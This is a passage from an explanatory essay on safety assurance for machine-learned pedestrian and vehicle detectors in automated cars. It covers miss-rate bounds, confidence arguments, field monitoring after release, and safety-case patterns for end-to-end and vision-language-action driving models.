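Their worked example concerns cars, not pedestrians. A vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, which it detects with a laser scanner ten times per second. The stopping manoeuvre lasts at most 55 scans. As in the earlier example of a tracked car, it takes at least 14 missed scans to cause a crash. Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the car ahead in scans from the KITTI dataset:

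| Scene | Test scans | Observed miss rate | Upper limit used | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 490 |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are gives a dangerous sequence in about one of 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the car meets this situation every 500 metres. Their final bound is $2.2\times10^{-7}$ per scan, which at 40 km/h amounts to one crash per 5,000 kilometres. They chose deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and they use the example to illustrate the method, not to claim that the car is safe. A developer who compares such a figure with a target has to convert it to the same unit first.

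Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the bound, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. The upper limit for these scenes is high because the sample contains only 67 scans. With 1,479 crowded scans and the same observed miss rate, the bound would drop to about a ninth of its current value. Developers can use this kind of calculation to see where more test data would help most.

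The weak point is again the assumption of independence, because the binomial formula that gives the chance of 14 misses treats each scan as independent of the others. Salay and colleagues doubt this for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one in every 1,000 stopped cars is of a kind the detector never recognises, those cars alone would cause one crash per 1,000 approaches, ten times the whole bound, but would barely change the observed miss rate of 5.2%. The firefighter has the same effect for a pedestrian detector.

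Salay and colleagues do not estimate the residual. As a possible starting point, they mention a list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. But that list describes crashes of human drivers. People seldom fail to recognise a firefighter as a person, so their accident records contain little about a machine that makes this mistake.

### Whether the evidence supports the numbers

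Each number in these calculations depends on tests that may be unsuitable. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces the chain from triggering condition to harm further back, to causes such as gaps in the training data. It assigns evidence to four places in this chain: measured failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses, measures that work during driving, and measures taken during design.

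For the measures that work during driving, he wants a separate "diagnostic coverage" for each class of error, meaning the share of such errors that they detect. In the example with 10,000 encounters, the coverage is 80% or 40%. In Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, the suggested run-time measure against people missed through poor generalisation is a comparison with other sensors, while out-of-distribution detection appears only as a measure against false positives. An overall coverage figure could therefore look respectable even if a monitor caught nearly all false positives but hardly any missed people.

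Burton regards every measured failure rate as an approximation, because nobody fully knows how often each input occurs on the road. He calls the final inference from test results to real performance a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

What would make it smaller is the subject of a paper from 2019. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, attach a second argument to each piece of evidence in a safety case. For a set of test images, this argument has to support four claims:

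- The images can reveal the faults that matter.
- They are representative of the conditions in which the detector will work.
- A good test result goes together with good performance.
- The result carries over to the whole domain, even where the causes of failure are unknown.

They tested this on partly hidden pedestrians. After training a small network on CityPersons, they searched for internal feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body. Ten such maps were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians in 383 images from Munich. When the researchers masked the lower half, the maps were active for only 5% to 25%. So a test set needs pedestrians with hidden legs specifically, not just a general share of "partly hidden" pedestrians. A miss rate alone would not have revealed this. The published results do not include how many of the masked pedestrians the network missed, so the experiment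 shows a possible weakness but does not measure the risk from it.

### A proof with a missing step

Safety arguments written in everyday language can also have gaps in their logic. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) translated a small safety argument into formulas and checked it with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the premises.

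Their argument concerns boxes that are too small to cover the whole pedestrian. For each training image, the developer measures how much a box would have to grow to cover the hand-drawn one. In the example, the largest factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so the software enlarges every box by these factors during driving. The goal is that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian within the ODD. Two claims were supposed to establish it:

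1. The training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD.
2. In the training data, the enlarged box always covers the hand-drawn box.

The proof failed because nothing in the two claims connects the hand-drawn box with the actual pedestrian. It succeeded only after Cheng and colleagues added a third claim, that the hand-drawn box covers the pedestrian, and a mathematical rule, that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

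The missing claim is often false, since KITTI contains many unlabelled objects. The first claim is even more demanding. Its formal version is that whatever holds for all training images also holds everywhere in the ODD. This is the strongest form of the claim about the semantic gap, and the proof assumes it. The method also does not help people whom the detector misses completely, because the software has no box to enlarge.

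The exercise is still worth repeating with larger arguments. For example, a theorem prover would expose the missing link between alarms and degradation modes in the 2018 goal tree.

Some methods combine the confidence in each piece of evidence into a confidence in the goal. Cheng and colleagues note that such a method could produce full confidence in the goal from full confidence in the two original claims, even though the goal did not follow from them. They therefore regard the combined figure as an upper bound.

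### Putting a number on confidence

Diemert and Weber (2026) compare three methods of this kind in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. In all three, a person rates each piece of evidence and sets rules for combining the ratings, and a program then calculates the confidence in the top claim.

The first method uses ordinary probabilities. If a claim needs four supporting claims, each believed with 90% probability, the simplest rule gives 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is correct if the four are independent. If all four depend on the same list of road conditions and are true or false together, the correct value is 90%. The user can also set a "leakage", the probability that the claim is false even though all its supporting claims are true. Leakage can account for a forgotten premise, like the one about the hand-drawn boxes, but the user has to guess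 its size.

The second method, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, asks for both a judgement and the confidence behind it. The third, Certus, lets users work with verbal levels of belief. Diemert and Weber, who developed Certus, estimate the work for a safety case with about 350 elements:

| Method | Typical number of decisions | Typical effort | Decisions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 480 | 14 hours | 971 |
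| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 hours | 1,716 |
| Certus | 390 | 13 hours | 10,141 |

The hours are based on five minutes to rate each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how ratings combine. Diemert and Weber chose these times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations. If the times are about right, a carmaker could manage the few days' work. But the study measures only effort, so it gives no reason to believe that a calculated confidence of 90% is correct nine times out of ten. A developer can use such a method to find the weakest branch of an argument, but the final percentage can't replace a count of the people still in danger.

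### Revising the estimate after release

Once cars are on the road, developers can use their recordings to correct both the description and the estimate. Suppose reviewers look at a random sample of 2,000 encounters and find 36 that the description does not cover. The share outside the description then rises from the assumed 1% to 1.8%, and the number of remaining cases rises from 8.4 to about 15. If several of the 36 involve firefighters, the developers add firefighters to the description, collect images, retrain the detector and repeat the tests. Encounters with firefighters then count as inside the description, with their own measured miss rate.

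Burton and McDermid call this continuous assurance, and want manufacturers to define risk indicators before release and monitor them afterwards. The indicators cover the environment, user behaviour, the state of the technical system, and the assumptions in the safety case itself. When an indicator leaves its permitted range, the manufacturer can run more tests, change the system or restrict the ODD. In 2023 they knew of no public data on such feedback in the car industry, so the proposal had little practical record.

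The way cars select recordings can make the feedback misleading. Because a car cannot detect all of its own misses, many systems would upload only the cases that a monitor flags. In the example where the monitor flags 12 of 30 misses, the developers receive 12 recordings. If they still believe that the monitor catches 80% of misses, they conclude that there were 15, of which 3 went unflagged. Adding the 1.2 flagged cases that cautious driving does not resolve, they estimate 4.2 remaining cases, when the true number is 19.2. The field data would suggest that the car is twice as safe as predicted, when it is less than half as safe. To avoid this, developers also need randomly chosen recordings, and people or independent sensors to find the pedestrians in them.

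Rare conditions cause a different problem, because there may be very many of them. Suppose 1,000 unknown conditions each occur in one encounter in a million, so that together they affect one encounter in 1,000. After 100,000 encounters, a fleet will have met only about 95 of these conditions. Even if developers fix each one perfectly, the risk from unknown conditions drops by less than a tenth. After a million encounters, about 368 conditions are still unseen.

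The Good–Turing estimate gives the rough probability that the next encounter will be of a kind never seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If reviewers have examined 100,000 encounters and found 40 kinds that occurred once, about 0.04% of future encounters will be of a new kind. If the detector misses all of these pedestrians and nothing else protects them, the risk from new kinds is 4 in 10,000, about half the original 8.4. The estimate works only if the recordings are a random sample, the roads do not change, and the reviewers notice when a pedestrian is unusual. It does not measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are.

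Counting harm directly is even slower. Burton and McDermid mention targets such as one hazardous event in ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, a fleet must drive about 30 million hours without such an event. That would take 10,000 cars, each driving two hours a day, about four years, and the software and the streets will have changed by then.

### Can anyone bound the gap before release?

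A sceptic can argue that no calculation made before release puts an upper limit on the risk from the semantic gap. Estimating this risk requires the share of encounters outside the description and the detector's miss rate in them. Developers have the least information about these two quantities because they use the description to help choose their data. Testing the whole system without any assumptions is also impractical. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a perception system safer than human drivers in Germany would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of the country's annual economic output. Using two redundant subsystems could cut the amount of data by a factor of almost 29,000, but only if they fail independently.

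Burton and McDermid accept much of this. They write that unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems, and that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how many are acceptable. They reply that manufacturers and regulators can manage the risk continuously. A manufacturer starts with a restricted task, monitors it, and adapts the system and its safety case as it discovers new conditions. They add that regulators could prohibit systems that meet no existing standard and have no equivalent justification.

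The reply is a convincing plan for reducing risk, but it does not supply the missing bound. After $n$ encounters without harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about $3/n$. At that rate, about three people would be harmed in the next $n$ encounters, however large $n$ is. A manufacturer that doubles its fleet's total experience at every stage therefore never gets a better guarantee from counting alone. Smaller steps help, and so does a trained safety driver in the early stages, who can prevent harm while the fleet gathers experience. Indicators that change before anyone gets hurt would help most, but Burton and McDermid consider them hard to define and call for more research.

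Before release, a developer can therefore honestly state only a conditional estimate. For instance, if at most 1% of encounters lie outside the description, the monitor catches at least 40% of the misses there, and the other two rates hold, then at most 19.2 cases remain per 10,000 encounters. Such an estimate is useful because a team can check each condition after release, and if one fails, a regulator can require the manufacturer to restrict the cars.

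### When one model replaces the detector

All these calculations assume a separate detector whose output people can compare with labels. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into driving commands and may produce no boxes. Without boxes, there is no miss rate to measure or confidence threshold to set, and the middle factor in the formula by Salay and colleagues disappears. A developer can still measure how often the car crashes in a given situation, but cannot split the result into perception errors and their consequences.

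Testing a driving model on how it drives measures what matters, so a pedestrian it ignores on a distant pavement no longer counts as an error. But this testing is more expensive. Recorded images are enough to count a detector's misses, but a driving model's actions change what the camera sees next, so a full test needs a simulator or a real drive. A partial substitute is to show the model the same image with and without a pedestrian and check whether its planned path changes.

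Burton and McDermid exclude end-to-end models from their proposals because these models raise many open issues. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) begins to fill this gap with a case study on end-to-end driving. It divides the safety case by phases of development, then examines each phase under six headings, such as method, measurement and environment. It also records "defeaters", which are explicit counterarguments that the developers have to answer. Defeaters give developers a way to include the missing firefighter in the argument, but only if someone thinks of him.

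In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) present two reusable GSN argument patterns for vision-language-action models, which take spoken or written instructions as well as images. One pattern is for rejecting dangerous instructions and the other is for accepting safe ones. They tried the patterns on SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its only sensor. Their hazard analysis covers what a dangerous instruction could cause in nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing.

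Passenger instructions widen the semantic gap because the description of the environment must now include what passengers may say. A passenger might tell the car to drive on because the figure ahead is only a statue. Whether the instruction is safe depends on whether the passenger is right, so the model must recognise a person before it can refuse. The safety case for SimLingo includes a goal that the model processes camera information properly, but its two patterns concern instructions, and Yu and colleagues leave patterns for inconsistent perception to future work. The SimLingo safety case therefore has no developed counterpart to the 2018 claim about the environment and its description.

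A developer could keep a conventional pedestrian detector alongside the end-to-end model and let the detector trigger braking, which would restore a component with a measurable miss rate. But if both learned from recordings of the same streets, both may fail to recognise a firefighter, and the developer would have to measure how often both miss the same person.
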